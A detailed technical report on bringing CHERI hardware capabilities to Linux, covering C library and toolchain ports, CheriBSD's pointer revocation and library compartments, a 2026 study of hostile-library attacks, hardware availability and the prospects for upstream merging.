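A distribution can use musl, but many programs expect glibc. Void Linux, which offers both, warns in its *musl* documentation that musl follows standards strictly and leaves out many common extensions, so software often needs changes. A developer who ports a server program from an ordinary distribution to CHERI Linux may therefore have to adapt it to musl as well as to capabilities.

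glibc is hard to build with LLVM because its developers wrote it for GNU tools. Seo (2024), in *Building glibc with LLVM*, notes that it relies on GCC's extensions to C and assumes the GNU assembler and linker. LLVM's developers do not intend to support some of those extensions, and others work differently in LLVM than in GCC.

Official glibc gained experimental support for building with Clang in version 2.43, released in January 2026, but only for ordinary 64-bit Arm and x86 systems. *The GNU C Library version 2.44 is now available, fixes 3 CVEs*, the July announcement forwarded by Coopersmith (2026), mentions neither CHERI nor Clang support for RISC-V. It lists faster RISC-V versions of `memcpy` and `memmove` that use vector instructions, but a CHERI port could not use these to copy memory that might contain pointers.

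An early CHERI version of glibc exists for RISC-V, according to the CHERI Alliance's roadmap. The Alliance's *User space support* says that a full port also needs to provide the user-space parts of temporal safety and library compartmentalization, and that developers still have to agree on the changes and document them.

The other option is to improve GCC, which the Alliance considers important unless LLVM can build a complete glibc-based distribution in the medium term. By mid-2026, neither option had produced a distribution in which every program uses capabilities.

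### BusyBox and Debian on Morello

Morello Linux came with two software environments. The smaller one ran BusyBox's basic tools as pure-capability programs with musl. The larger one was Debian, but the CHERI Alliance says it remained ordinary AArch64 software, built for 64-bit Arm processors without CHERI.

Debian users could still compile individual programs for capabilities. The Morello Project's guide recommends this approach because developers can keep their usual tools, including some that nobody has ported. A simple program needs no source changes, only different compiler options. The guide's example is statically linked, so the program file includes the C library.

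This arrangement suits experiments but does little to secure a whole machine. A developer who rebuilt a web server with capabilities would also have to rebuild its encryption and compression libraries and everything they depend on. Debian's shell, login service and package manager would still run without bounds on their pointers.

Arm also released an instruction emulator that runs Morello programs on ordinary Arm machines, such as some Amazon cloud servers. It runs only user programs, so developers can use it to help port applications but not to test the Morello kernel.

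For embedded systems, Morello developers used Yocto, a set of tools that builds custom Linux distributions from source. The Capable Hub's *Getting Started with Morello and Yocto* lists Linux 6.7, LLVM 15 and musl 1.2.4 in the Morello version. Arm has finished its development work, but outside contributors still fix build errors.

### What porting a program costs

The best-known estimate of how much code must change comes from a port of the KDE desktop and its supporting libraries, described in *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (Watson, Laurie and Richardson, 2021). The port changed roughly 1,600 of about 6 million lines of C and C++, or 0.026%. The 0.02% that Shaw quoted in 2025 comes from this paper.

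They also reviewed past vulnerabilities and judged that CHERI would probably have mitigated 91% of those in the X11 window system, 82% in the Qt toolkit and 43% in KDE itself. The lower figure for KDE suggests that more of its flaws were unrelated to memory.

Porting can take a lot of work even when few lines change, because someone has to find those lines, often by running the program until it faults, and a test suite may not reach all of them. KDE is also a favourable case because, as Shaw points out, software usually needs fewer changes the further it is from the hardware. By April 2025, Codasip's port of the Linux kernel had changed roughly ten times as large a proportion of the code as the KDE port.

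Allocators are harder to port because they create the bounds that other code relies on. Language runtimes also often manage their own memory, and many store either a number or a pointer in a single 64-bit word, which cannot hold a capability.

Recompiling a just-in-time (JIT) compiler for CHERI does not change the machine code that it generates while a program runs. Developers must also modify the compiler to generate different instructions and obtain capabilities that allow the new code to run.

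LLVM can compile pure-capability code, but according to the CHERI Alliance's roadmap, it still runs as an ordinary program rather than a pure-capability one. Many applications use LLVM as a library to generate code. PostgreSQL, for example, can use it to speed up queries, though it also works without LLVM. The Alliance thinks the lack of a pure-capability JIT version probably prevents developers from porting a good deal of software.

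### How far CheriBSD's packages carry over

Linux developers can reuse much of the work that went into CheriBSD's collection of more than 10,000 packages. The CHERI Alliance says in its notes on user-space support that many of the same open-source projects run on both systems. Some projects have accepted the CHERI fixes into their official versions, so Linux developers get them automatically. CheriBSD's developers keep the other fixes in separate forks, and Linux developers can apply them to their own packages.

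A fix that changes the type of a variable holding a pointer from `unsigned long` to `uintptr_t` should work on both CheriBSD and Linux. But many projects contain code that compiles only on Linux, such as code that calls `epoll` or `io_uring`. CheriBSD's developers had no reason to compile that code, so it may still contain the same kind of mistake. Packages that exist only for Linux, such as the service manager systemd, need to be ported separately.

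CheriBSD's developers have focused on porting desktop software, and the CHERI Alliance expects server and embedded systems to need more ports on both operating systems. The figure of 10,000 packages is therefore a better measure of how much C and C++ code can work with capabilities than of how soon a Linux server could use them.

### Differences that programs can see

Even a program that runs correctly on CheriBSD may behave differently on Linux. Metzger and Davis have begun to list the differences:

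| Interface | Difference |
|---|---|
| Capability faults | CheriBSD sends SIGPROT and Linux sends SIGSEGV |
| Failed system calls | The two systems use some error codes differently |
| `mmap` | CHERI Linux lacks some capability-related flags |
| Text output | `printf` and the function `strfcap` format capabilities differently |

A program may catch capability faults so that it can shut down one faulty component and continue. If it handles only SIGPROT, a capability fault will probably end the whole program on Linux, which raises SIGSEGV instead. Some language runtimes already catch SIGSEGV for other purposes, so on Linux they would have to work out whether each fault came from a missing page or a capability.

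Metzger and Davis warn that such differences make software more work to port and maintain. They also suggest that neither system may have the best design yet. They propose a CHERI extension to POSIX, the standard that defines many of the interfaces shared by Unix-like systems. By April 2026, they had started a portable test suite to go with their list, but the extension was still a long-term goal.

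### CHERI support enters official LLVM

For years, CHERI developers have maintained their own versions of LLVM, which fall behind the official one. The Capable Hub's *LLVM* shows that Codasip's newest version in December 2025 was based on LLVM 19, from July 2024. The official release in December 2025 was LLVM 21.1.8.

In *[RFC] Upstream target support for CHERI-enabled architectures*, Anderson, Clarke and colleagues proposed adding about 40,000 lines to the official LLVM project. The proposal covers RISC-V but leaves out Morello because it is a prototype. Other developers broadly supported the idea, partly because CHERI exposes mistakes in how LLVM handles pointers on other processors. One was uneasy about maintaining CHERI instructions that are not part of the RISC-V standard.

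The first RVY instructions entered official LLVM on 29 May 2026. Richardson (2026), in *[RISC-V][MC] Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)*, added support for assembling and disassembling most of the base set, following draft 0.9.8.2. Loads, stores and jumps were to follow in later changes, so official LLVM could encode an instruction that narrows a capability's bounds but not one that reads memory through it. Developers still needed a separate version of LLVM to compile CHERI Linux or its programs.

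The plans Anderson presented in April also leave support for hybrid code out of official LLVM for now. This favours Codasip's all-capability kernel, because a hybrid kernel like Arm's would still need a separate compiler.

### Debugging, Yocto and Rust

The Capable Hub spends much of its effort updating older CHERI tools. Its *Our Recent Work and Next Steps* (2026) reports that the Hub's engineers had moved the CHERI version of the debugger GDB from release 14.1 to 17.1 and were moving Codasip's compiler to LLVM 21.

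GDB can show a capability's bounds and permissions, but according to the Morello Project's debugger guide, the Linux kernel does not let a debugger write capabilities into another process by default. An administrator can allow this with the setting `cheri.ptrace_forge_cap`, which lets the debugger create any capability in the program. The kernel and GDB must also be compatible. Brodsky once had to delay a set of kernel changes until a new version of GDB supported them.

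The Capable Hub also improves meta-cheri, the Yocto configuration for CHERI Linux. By March 2026, meta-cheri could include both pure-capability and ordinary versions of libraries, so unported programs could run beside ported ones. The engineers were working to merge it with the configuration for Morello.

Rust is becoming necessary because the Linux kernel and some newer distributions include Rust code. A pure-capability program cannot directly use a Rust library compiled with ordinary pointers, even if the library has no memory errors. A group at the University of Kent and, independently, the companies CyberHive and Embecosm have built Rust compilers for Morello. Anderson and colleagues expect such a compiler to be much easier to maintain once official LLVM supports CHERI, because Rust's compiler uses LLVM.

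Rust already has a function that extracts a pointer's address and another that creates a pointer with a new address from an existing pointer. These correspond closely to what CHERI hardware does with capabilities. Older Rust code that converts pointers to integers and back would still need changes.

### Python, machine-learning libraries and databases

PostgreSQL is the major server program closest to working on CHERI Linux. Davis and colleagues ran it on CheriBSD in 2019, and in March 2026 The Capable Hub's engineers were adding version 15 to meta-cheri for Linux. The engineers did not report test results or say whether it could run a realistic workload.

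The University of Cambridge had ported Python to Morello by late 2024, but Shaw listed the RISC-V version as work still to do. The Capable Hub's *CHERI Enabled Software*, a public list of ported software, included no Python, database or machine-learning library in March 2026. The list concentrates on basic tools and is still growing, so some ports may be missing from it.

A machine-learning library would combine several of the harder porting problems. Such libraries usually have a Python interface, their own memory allocators and a lot of C++ code, and some generate machine code at run time. Even a CPU-only version, without NVIDIA's CUDA, would need a working Python port and many other libraries.

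## Protections Linux still lacks, and the 2026 attack study

A program compiled for capability Linux gets bounds on its pointers. On CheriBSD it can also get temporal safety for its heap and a separate compartment for each library. Linux has neither in usable form. In January 2026, four researchers tested what a hostile library could reach on both systems and found gaps in CheriBSD's protections as well.

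### How CheriBSD revokes old pointers

Suppose a server program frees a 64-byte session record while another part of the program still holds a pointer to it. Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues (2024), in *Cornucopia Reloaded*, describe how CheriBSD's allocator and kernel together make that pointer harmless:

1. The allocator puts the record in quarantine instead of reusing it. It marks the record in a bitmap that has one bit for every 16 bytes of memory, so this record takes four bits.
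2. Once the quarantine holds more than a quarter of the heap, and at least 8 MiB, the allocator asks the kernel for a sweep. Sweeping after every `free` would be far too slow.
3. The kernel briefly stops the program's threads. It checks the capabilities in their registers, and any that it is keeping for the program, and clears the tags of those that point to marked memory.
4. The threads resume while a background thread checks the capabilities in the program's memory in the same way.
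5. After the sweep, the allocator can reuse the record's memory. The old pointer has lost its tag, so the program faults if it tries to use it.

To decide whether a capability points to marked memory, the kernel looks up its base, because its current address may lie outside the object.

Step 4 is difficult because the program is running during the sweep. It could load an old pointer from a page the kernel has not checked yet and store it in a page the kernel has already checked. A *load barrier* prevents this. Each processor core has a generation bit, and so does each page's entry in the page table, which maps the program's addresses to physical memory. In step 3, the kernel flips the bit in the cores but not in the page table entries. If the program then loads a valid capability from a page with the old bit, the processor traps to the kernel, which checks the whole page, updates its bit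 and lets the load continue.

Earlier designs had no load barrier. CHERIvoke stopped the program for the entire sweep. Its successor, Cornucopia, swept while the program ran, then stopped it to recheck every page where the program had written capabilities during the sweep.

The allocator can't reuse memory freed during a sweep until the next sweep ends, because the kernel may already have scanned past pointers to that memory. The kernel increments a counter at the start and end of each sweep, so the counter is odd while a sweep is running. The allocator can reuse memory freed at count 4 once the counter reaches 6, but it has to wait until 8 to reuse memory freed at count 5.

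### What revocation costs

Filardo and colleagues ran pure-capability programs on Morello boards with and without revocation, so the overheads below exclude those of CHERI itself. `xalancbmk`, which transforms XML documents, and `omnetpp`, which simulates networks, were the slowest of eight standard benchmarks. gRPC is a system programs use to send each other requests.

| Program and measure | Cornucopia | Cornucopia Reloaded |
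|---|---|---|
| `xalancbmk`, extra running time | 29.7% | 29.4% |
| `omnetpp`, extra running time | 24.8% | 23.1% |
| `xalancbmk`, extra memory traffic | 68% | 60% |
| `omnetpp`, extra memory traffic | 50% | 45% |
| PostgreSQL, gap between median and 99th-percentile transaction | Just under 10 ms | 5.4 ms |
| gRPC, lost throughput | 12.88% | 12.82% |
| gRPC, 99th-percentile delay relative to no revocation | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
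| gRPC, 99.9th-percentile delay relative to no revocation | 9.9 times | 9.6 times |
| gRPC, average time with all threads stopped | 8.7 ms | 0.3 ms |

The load barrier greatly shortened the pauses but did little to reduce total running time. Two of the eight benchmarks freed so little memory that they never triggered a sweep. PostgreSQL needed nearly 15 sweeps a second, because its server process recycled 55 GiB of memory through a heap that averaged 23 MiB.

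The gRPC results are probably the best guide to how a busy server would perform, because the background sweep competed with the server for the same processor cores. In the other tests, the sweep had a core to itself. Filardo and colleagues suspect that this competition contributed to the long delays, along with an allocator rule that makes the program wait when the quarantine is too full. They had not tuned the rule or the sweep's priority, so some of the delay may be avoidable.

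The slowdown also depends on the hardware. The original *Cornucopia* paper reported an average slowdown of less than 2% and a worst case of 8.9%, but those figures came from an experimental processor on a reprogrammable chip. Morello runs at 2.5 GHz, and extra memory traffic slows a fast processor more.

### What revocation leaves open

A program can still use an old pointer until the sweep reaches it. Filardo and colleagues consider this tolerable because an attacker cannot use the pointer to corrupt a new object. *CHERI-D* (2026), which proposes a hardware alternative, treats the delay as a period when old pointers remain exploitable. Both positions are reasonable, since quarantine prevents the most useful attacks on freed memory and yet an attacker with the old pointer could still read any password in the session record.

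Revocation also does not erase the contents of freed memory. Suppose the session record held a pointer to an encryption key the program is still using. The sweep leaves that pointer alone because the key is not in quarantine. If `malloc` later gives the record's 64 bytes to other code without clearing them, that code receives a working pointer to the key. *PoisonCap* (2026) lists this lack of *initialization safety* among the main shortcomings of CheriBSD's design. It cites a 2019 analysis by Microsoft's security team, which found that CHERI's spatial and temporal safety would have mitigated over 55% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft had patched. Uninitialized memory caused another 12%.

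Revocation can, however, provide the protection that PCuABI lacks when a program unmaps a whole reservation. Filardo and colleagues changed CheriBSD to quarantine the reservation's addresses until a sweep has revoked the old capabilities, but they did not measure the overhead.

*PICASSO* (2026) calls sweeping "the most contested aspect of CHERI" and proposes *coloured capabilities*, which would need fewer sweeps. The general idea is to give each allocation a colour, store the colour in both the memory and the pointer, and change the memory's colour on `free`. Old pointers then stop working immediately, and the system needs a sweep only when it runs out of colours for a piece of memory. Filardo and colleagues estimate that combining colours with CHERI could cut the overhead of revocation about tenfold. The combination would require new hardware, while CheriBSD's method already runs on Morello.

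### The work to bring revocation to Linux

The CHERI Alliance's roadmap classes user-space temporal safety on Linux as research and notes that there had been no feasibility study. *MMU-based Revocation* (Kurd and Mazzinghi, April 2026) later reported that Codasip was porting Cornucopia Reloaded to Linux on CHERI-RISC-V, but gave no test results or completion date.

The RISC-V design uses four bits in each page-table entry to provide the load barrier and to record which pages have received capabilities, so that the kernel can skip the others. CheriBSD already supports revocation on RISC-V under an older draft of the standard, and its developers have patches for the newer one, so Codasip has working code to follow.

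Much of the remaining difficulty lies in the kernel, which keeps pointers for programs. Filardo and colleagues call these pointers one of their largest engineering challenges. If the kernel missed one during a sweep, it could later return a pointer to memory that the allocator had reused. On Linux, the kernel would have to check many such pointers, including the values that programs register with `epoll` and the pointers in pending `io_uring` requests. CheriBSD's kernel handles each such subsystem separately, and it finishes or aborts any system calls in progress before it sweeps. That is usually quick, but eight of the pauses in the PostgreSQL tests lasted more than 10 ms.

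Large pages, which many servers use to speed up memory access, are another problem because when a program hits the load barrier, the kernel has to check the whole page before the program can continue. A 2 MiB page is 512 times the size of an ordinary one. Kurd and Mazzinghi note that splitting large pages also has a high overhead, and that the kernel should not scan a physical page twice when it appears at several addresses.

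Linux also needs an allocator that can quarantine memory. CheriBSD uses a shim that intercepts calls to `malloc` and `free`, and a similar one might work on Linux before anyone changes musl or glibc. According to CHERI Alliance's *New InnovateUK-funded project to merge CHERI support into FreeBSD*, the developers moving CheriBSD's features into official FreeBSD plan to replace the shim with revocation inside the allocator, which they expect to improve performance. Randal and colleagues suggest starting the glibc work on CheriBSD's Linux emulation, where developers could test the allocator before the Linux kernel is ready.

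### How CheriBSD separates libraries

Revocation does not stop a library from misusing pointers it is entitled to have. CheriBSD's second protection, *c18n* (short for "compartmentalization"), puts each of a program's shared libraries in its own compartment.

CheriBSD's *Library compartmentalization* tutorial explains this with a small program that reads a password and compares it with the correct one. A flaw in the reading code might let an attacker take control of that code without exceeding any pointer's bounds. If the code is part of the main program, the attacker can then read the correct password from a global variable. The tutorial moves the reading code to a separate library, which has no capability for that variable.

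The run-time linker, or loader, sets up the compartments when the program starts. A library's file lists the outside functions and variables it uses, and the loader gives the library capabilities only for those. For a function in another library, the capability is a sealed entry point to a short piece of code that switches compartments, similar to the trampolines in Almatary's kernel.

Each library also gets its own stack. In an ordinary program, a function and its caller share a stack, so hostile code can search the caller's local variables and data left by earlier calls. Separate stacks required changing how functions pass arguments, because functions such as `printf` normally read some of their arguments from the caller's stack. All pure-capability programs on CheriBSD now follow the new convention, so existing ones can use compartments without being recompiled.

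The loader has to hold capabilities for every library, so an error in it can undermine all the compartments. CheriBSD's design also has to trust the kernel, the C and C++ run-time libraries and the threading library. In the manual page CheriBSD's *compartmentalization, c18n*, the developers list known weaknesses, including these:

- Any compartment can access the thread-local variables of any other.
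- Signal handlers can read and change the saved registers of another compartment's code.
- Some function pointers from assembly code bypass the switching code.
- Calls such as `open` and `ptrace` give a compartment far more power than most libraries need, so the programmer has to block or check them.

CheriBSD 26.07, released on 24 July 2026, strengthens the compartments. It now always wraps function pointers in programs that use compartments, which was previously optional, and it sets tighter bounds on code capabilities. A new layout for thread-local variables should let a later release separate those variables too. The compartments can run a full desktop, but the release notes (CheriBSD, 2026) still describe them as "neither complete nor intended to be secure". The notes list no changes to revocation, which has been part of CheriBSD since version 23.11.

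Linux is further behind on compartments than on revocation. The CHERI Alliance expects the port to need modest kernel changes and substantial work on the loader, but its roadmap reports no feasibility study. When Shaw spoke in August 2025, Codasip had only said it intended to work on library compartments.

### Four ways out of a library

Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026), in *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, tested both systems on Morello boards. They assumed that an attacker controls one library in a program, for instance because someone tampered with its code before the developer installed it. The attacker wants data belonging to the main program or another library. In their model, the hostile library may call common functions such as `malloc`, but may not make direct system calls or use Linux's special files for accessing a process's memory.

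All four techniques look for capabilities that other code has left accessible. One capability can give access to memory that holds more, so the researchers wrote a search that follows each capability it finds.

*Stack walking* searches the data of earlier function calls on a shared stack. The *dlopen leak* exploits `dlopen`, the function that loads a library while a program is running. `dlopen` returns a handle that programs are supposed to treat as opaque, but on both systems it is a usable pointer to the loader's internal records, which contain capabilities for the loaded libraries and the main program. *Heap scavenging* searches newly allocated memory for pointers left by its previous owner. In *heap storing*, the library frees memory but keeps its pointers to it, then waits for the program to reuse that memory.

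The researchers used two test programs on Morello Linux. One was a minimal program with a number on its stack or heap that the library was not supposed to reach. The other came from Arm's sample code and kept a secret key in a sealed structure. On CheriBSD, they tested the techniques against separate stacks and revocation.

| Technique | Morello Linux, minimal program | Morello Linux, Arm's sealed-key example | CheriBSD with both protections |
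|---|---|---|---|
| Stack walking | Worked | Worked | Stopped by separate stacks |
| `dlopen` leak | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Heap scavenging | Worked | Failed | Worked |
| Heap storing | Worked | Failed | Stopped by revocation |

In Arm's example, sealing protected the key until the hostile library found the unsealing capability, which an earlier function call had left on the stack. The `dlopen` leak gave access to the same stack by another route. The heap techniques failed because the example kept neither the key nor the unsealing capability on the heap, so their failure is not evidence of a general defence.

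Heap scavenging worked on CheriBSD despite revocation because the pointers it finds refer to memory that is still in use. The evidence for it is weaker than for the other techniques because, in the published test, the hostile library received the address of the freed memory it was looking for. The researchers say the method could also search for any valid capability, but how much an attacker would find depends on what the program leaves behind. They also note that earlier work found scavenging ineffective against snmalloc, one of CheriBSD's allocators.

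The study's final demonstration used the `dlopen` leak on CheriBSD to take a private encryption key from the main program, with compartments turned on. The search found a capability for 2 MiB of heap memory, including the key, among pointers reachable through the threading library. This attack was also made easier because the key's region had been located with a debugger and the key was in an easily recognisable text format.

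### What the attacks do and do not undermine

The attacks used valid pointers that the hostile library should not have been able to obtain. None of them forged a capability or reached outside a capability's bounds, so Guzairov and colleagues blame the operating systems, compilers and loaders, not the CHERI architecture. A buffer overflow in a non-malicious program would still fault on both systems.

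The Morello Linux results are less surprising than those for CheriBSD, where the `dlopen` leak defeated a facility meant to isolate libraries. Morello Linux has no facility that creates compartments for ordinary libraries, although Arm supplied sample code to show how developers could build them. Under PCuABI, a library that runs on the program's stack can read the whole stack. The tests confirm that compiling a program for capabilities does not by itself isolate its libraries.

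The researchers left out system calls, which made the attacker's job harder than it might be in practice. For example, hostile code on Morello Linux could create a child process that uses `ptrace` to read the parent's memory. CheriBSD had a similar weakness. The manual for its previous release, 25.03, warned that compartments could make arbitrary system calls to gain privileges. A finished facility on either system would have to restrict system calls as well as stop the four techniques.

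The attacker could also plant hostile code in a library from the start, which CheriBSD's design does not allow for. CheriBSD's developers assume that a library's code is harmless when the program starts and that an attacker takes control of it later, perhaps with a malicious image file. They exclude attacks on the systems that build and distribute software. The timing matters for the `dlopen` leak because the loader gives no `dlopen` capability to an image library that never uses the function. An attacker who takes over that library later may therefore be unable to call `dlopen`, but a library author who plants hostile code can declare that the library needs it. The timing matters less for heap scavenging, because most libraries legitimately need `malloc`.

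Guzairov and colleagues did not test CHERI Linux. Similar techniques would probably work there, because its RISC-V C library builds on Arm's port of musl and the system has no finished revocation or library compartments. The pure-capability kernel would not help, since the attacks stay within a single user program.

### Proposed fixes and the response so far

For the `dlopen` leak, the researchers propose that the loader seal the handle before returning it. Programs could still pass the handle back to the loader, and only the loader would have the key to unseal it. This should break little existing software, because programs are not supposed to look inside the handle. But the loader would have to protect its key, and Arm's example shows how easily that can fail.

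A sealed handle would also leave open other ways to gain privileges. CheriBSD's developers warn that `dlopen` can load libraries with more privileges than the caller has, and that `elf_aux_info` can return highly privileged pointers. Linux programs get similar pointers from PCuABI's auxiliary vector, and a compartment facility for Linux would have to keep those pointers from most libraries.

The researchers suggest countering heap scavenging either by clearing memory before the allocator reuses it, which would slow allocation, or by giving trusted and untrusted code separate allocators, which would use more memory. Clearing is the more complete defense, because a single leaked pointer to the trusted heap would defeat the separation. For the other two attack techniques, they recommend that Linux adopt per-compartment stacks and revocation, which CheriBSD already has. They also advise programmers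 to seal especially sensitive data, whatever other protection a program has.

CheriBSD's current manual lists as a known issue that code can use `dlopen` to reach the loader's private data, and says a future release should fix it. The 25.03 manual did not mention the issue. The developers may have added it in response to the study, but they do not say so. The notes for version 26.07 do not announce a fix. Arm has finished its work on Morello Linux, so building these protections for Linux now falls mainly to the CHERI Linux developers.

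## The distance to a production Linux server in December 2026

Missing protections are only part of what keeps CHERI Linux off GPU servers. A GPU server's *host*, the ordinary computer that starts jobs and feeds data to the GPUs, would need a processor with CHERI, and no company appears to sell a suitable one. It would also need firmware, network drivers and regular updates. The latest known position on each requirement is:

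| What the host needs | Latest status | As of |
|---|---|---|
| A processor on sale | Prototypes, licensable designs and microcontrollers only | November 2026 |
| A ratified instruction set | Draft 0.9.9 | August 2026 |
| Support in official Linux | Small general fixes sent, but apparently no CHERI support | March 2026 |
| UEFI boot | CHERI work not started | March 2026 |
| ACPI | Fully or partly disabled | April 2025 |
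| KVM | Ordinary guests only on Morello, nothing for RISC-V | March 2026 |
| Containers | No Go compiler for capabilities | March 2026 |
| RDMA | Effect on tags still needs analysis | March 2026 |
| InfiniBand | Fully or partly disabled | April 2025 |
| A maintained server distribution | None, although embedded builds exist | March 2026 |
| Security updates | No regular service announced | January 2026 |

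Most of the March 2026 entries come from the Linux roadmap by Randal and colleagues. Parts of the roadmap may be older, because it still describes a full pure-capability kernel for RISC-V as future work.

### Processors with CHERI

Today's GPU servers use x86 or Arm processors without CHERI. For x86, Edge reports only an initial sketch of how CHERI could fit.

Morello comes closest to a server processor, with four cores at 2.5 GHz. But *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) calls it experimental and notes that Arm made only a limited number of boards. Developers still use the boards, and according to Murray, the Capable Hub gives open-source CHERI projects free remote access to them.

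Arm does not appear to have announced a successor to Morello. In 2022, Frascino told Linux developers that Morello was "not a committed architecture". Jon Peddie Research's *Codasip bets the company on secure compute* says Arm found "no commercial argument" for CHERI, but this is an analyst's explanation, not a statement by Arm.

Codasip's X730 is a design that chip makers can license. Design & Reuse's *Why Codasip went all‑in on CHERI* (2026) says the company also offers development platforms, but the published Linux tests used an FPGA. In April 2026, Codasip promised a range of complete CHERI chips, but none appears to have gone on sale by December.

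SCI Semiconductor is the company nearest to selling its own chips, but its ICENI chips are microcontrollers. They use the CHERIoT project's processor core, which is comparable to Arm's microcontroller range, so they could not run a Linux server. According to the project, the first chips were on their way back from the factory in November 2025, and SCI planned mass production for 2026 (CHERIoT, 2025). A year later, *SCI Semiconductor* (Hackett, 2026) still described the company as developing ICENI microcontrollers and processors.

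The open-source CVA6 core can boot CHERI Linux, but its first product will probably be a secure enclave rather than a Linux server. *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI* (Davis, 2026) describes a British-funded project to turn the core into such an enclave, a small protected processor that handles sensitive tasks inside a larger chip.

### Who owns and funds Codasip's team

CHERI Linux depends heavily on Codasip, whose engineers wrote the RISC-V kernel. The company put itself up for sale in July 2025 and hoped to find a buyer within three months. Codasip said at the time that European Union and national bodies had awarded it more than €119 million in grants and equity funding, most of which it had yet to receive.

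In April 2026, Codasip announced that it would sell its low-end processor business and concentrate on secure designs (Codasip, 2026). Jon Peddie Research took this as a strong sign that Codasip had failed to sell the whole company on acceptable terms. xpu.pub (2026) judged that Codasip had not been viable as a supplier of processor designs and needed a new strategy.

The buyer was Onsemi, an American chip maker. Jon Peddie Research's *Onsemi picks up Codasip’s low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million* (2026) reports that the deal included 27 of about 260 employees and a licence for Codasip's design software. Codasip remains a separate company and kept most of its publicly funded projects. It also kept its CHERI work, so it presumably kept the Linux team too.

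Codasip's chief executive, Ron Black, sees growing demand from defence and critical national infrastructure. SCI's finances also suggest a small market that relies on governments. It raised £5 million from investors in September 2026 and says it has £7.7 million in government contracts. Developing a competitive server processor would cost far more than that.

### An instruction set still in draft

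Chip makers want a final standard because they cannot change a processor's instructions after manufacturing it. In May 2026, RISC-V International classed its CHERI standard, RVY, as "stable", which means anything could still change but only limited changes are likely. The organisation normally freezes a standard before ratifying it.

The latest known draft of the RISC-V CHERI specification, 0.9.9, dates from August. RISC-V International's *Release with small clarifications following v0.9.9-ar20260707* (2026) lists mostly clarifications and formatting changes, which suggests that the main part is nearly finished. RISC-V International's *Ratified ISA Extensions*, whose newest entry is from October 2025, does not include CHERI, and the organization does not appear to have announced ratification by early December.

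A late change to the instruction encoding shows why manufacturers might wait. Version 0.9.8 of the RISC-V CHERI specification moved the CHERI instructions to a different part of the encoding space after an architecture review, according to RISC-V International's *Notable changes in the RISC-V CHERI specification since v0.9.7.1*. The same operation therefore has different binary codes in the older and newer drafts.

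CHERI Linux still targeted version 0.9.3 of the draft specification in January 2026. Its existing binaries would not work on a processor that follows the newer drafts, so developers have to update the compiler and rebuild everything. They can load a revised design onto a reprogrammable chip, but a company that had manufactured processors for version 0.9.3 could not change the encodings in those processors.

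A server will need more than a ratified RVY. Version 1.0 leaves out CHERI support for the hypervisor extension, which helps one machine run several operating systems. RISC-V International also plans separate *profiles*, which list the extensions software can expect on a given class of processor. A Linux distribution needs such a list to build one set of packages for processors from different companies.

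### Why a large fork is expensive to maintain

Until official Linux supports CHERI, someone has to keep a separate version, or fork, up to date. In April 2025, the fork Shaw described had changes in 4,133 files. A new version of Linux comes out every nine or ten weeks, usually with more than 10,000 changes, and many of them affect files that the fork also changes.

If official developers and the CHERI team have edited the same lines, the version-control software reports a conflict and a developer has to resolve it. Other problems cause no conflict. Suppose an official developer adds this code to the invented sensor driver:

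```c
unsigned long buf = (unsigned long)kmalloc(len, GFP_KERNEL);
memcpy((void *)buf, data, len);    /* faults on CHERI */
```

The CHERI team has not changed these lines, so they merge without a conflict. On CHERI, the copy faults because an `unsigned long` cannot keep the pointer's tag. The compiler can warn about this, but it may miss a new structure with too little room for capabilities. Finding that could require a test that uses the driver.

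The CHERI team has to repeat this work for every version it adopts, and any delay also holds up security fixes. Codasip has kept fairly close to official Linux, but in January 2026 the separate Morello branch still used a two-year-old version. CheriBSD also lags behind FreeBSD, despite its larger and more experienced team. According to the project, its July 2026 release uses FreeBSD code from May 2025.

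If the Linux maintainers merged the CHERI changes, a developer who altered a shared function would normally have to update the CHERI code as well. This would move much of the maintenance work from the CHERI team to other Linux developers, most of whom do not use CHERI.

### What Linux developers have said

Arm discussed that burden with Linux developers in 2022. Frascino reported that the maintainers of Linux's 64-bit Arm code were not keen on supporting Morello unless Arm committed to the architecture, so Arm kept its port separate.

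The hardest technical question was how to handle `long`, because Linux developers rely on it being the same size as a pointer. Arnd Bergmann first thought Linux would eventually need a mass conversion from `unsigned long` to `uintptr_t`, and called the idea "entirely uncontroversial".

Matthew Wilcox, another Linux developer, disagreed. He said Linus Torvalds, who has the final say on official Linux, had been "completely opposed" to `uintptr_t` when they last discussed it. Wilcox suggested making both `long` and pointers 128 bits wide inside the kernel, which would keep their sizes equal and avoid the mass conversion.

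Frascino saw two difficulties with that. Programs would probably keep a 64-bit `long` to save memory, so developers would still have to convert every `long` in the structures that programs share with the kernel. And to hold a valid capability, a `long` would need the tag as well as 128 bits. Frascino expected such a type to have a "devastating effect" on performance.

Bergmann then agreed with Torvalds that breaking the link between the two sizes would be "crazy difficult", because it would waste the time of developers who had no interest in 128-bit pointers. Bergmann proposed leaving the question to Arm's experiments and working first on other parts, such as system calls and `ioctl` commands.

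Torvalds's view comes second-hand from Wilcox and is at least four years old. It still matters because Codasip's kernel uses `uintptr_t` in the way he reportedly opposed. Codasip could reduce the number of changes, but a pure-capability kernel has to keep pointers in a type that preserves their tags.

Redefining `__user` as a capability made the compiler reject code that misused the annotation, and Arm sent small fixes for some of this code to official Linux. These fixes also improve ordinary Linux, so its developers could take them without accepting CHERI. In March 2026, Murray said The Capable Hub was submitting "trivial" patches to official projects, but did not name the projects.

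Nobody appears to have submitted CHERI support itself to the official kernel. Shaw said in August 2025 that the CHERI Linux team was submitting its LLVM work first. Randal and colleagues call merging CHERI support into Linux a longer-term goal and say it will require widely available hardware. That creates a deadlock like the one Faily describes, in which hardware and software suppliers each wait for evidence from the other.

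Almatary's small pure-capability port is another possible route, but it depends on Linux's support for systems without a memory-management unit. Edge reports that an audience member at Shaw's talk, citing a talk by Bergmann, warned that Linux would drop that support around 2028.

### FreeBSD's funded merge

The CHERI Alliance has announced a 22-month project at Capabilities Limited that aims to get CHERI into FreeBSD 16.0, due in December 2027. Innovate UK, a British government agency, is funding it. The timetable is for producing patches, and FreeBSD's own developers decide which to accept.

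| Stage | Planned dates | Progress reported in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure-capability kernel | September 2025 to March 2026 | Boots on Morello and RISC-V, with patches still in review |
| Pure-capability programs | April to September 2026 | Libraries largely merged, run-time linker in progress |
| Library compartments | October 2026 to February 2027 | Not yet due |
| Heap temporal safety | March to June 2027 | Not yet due |

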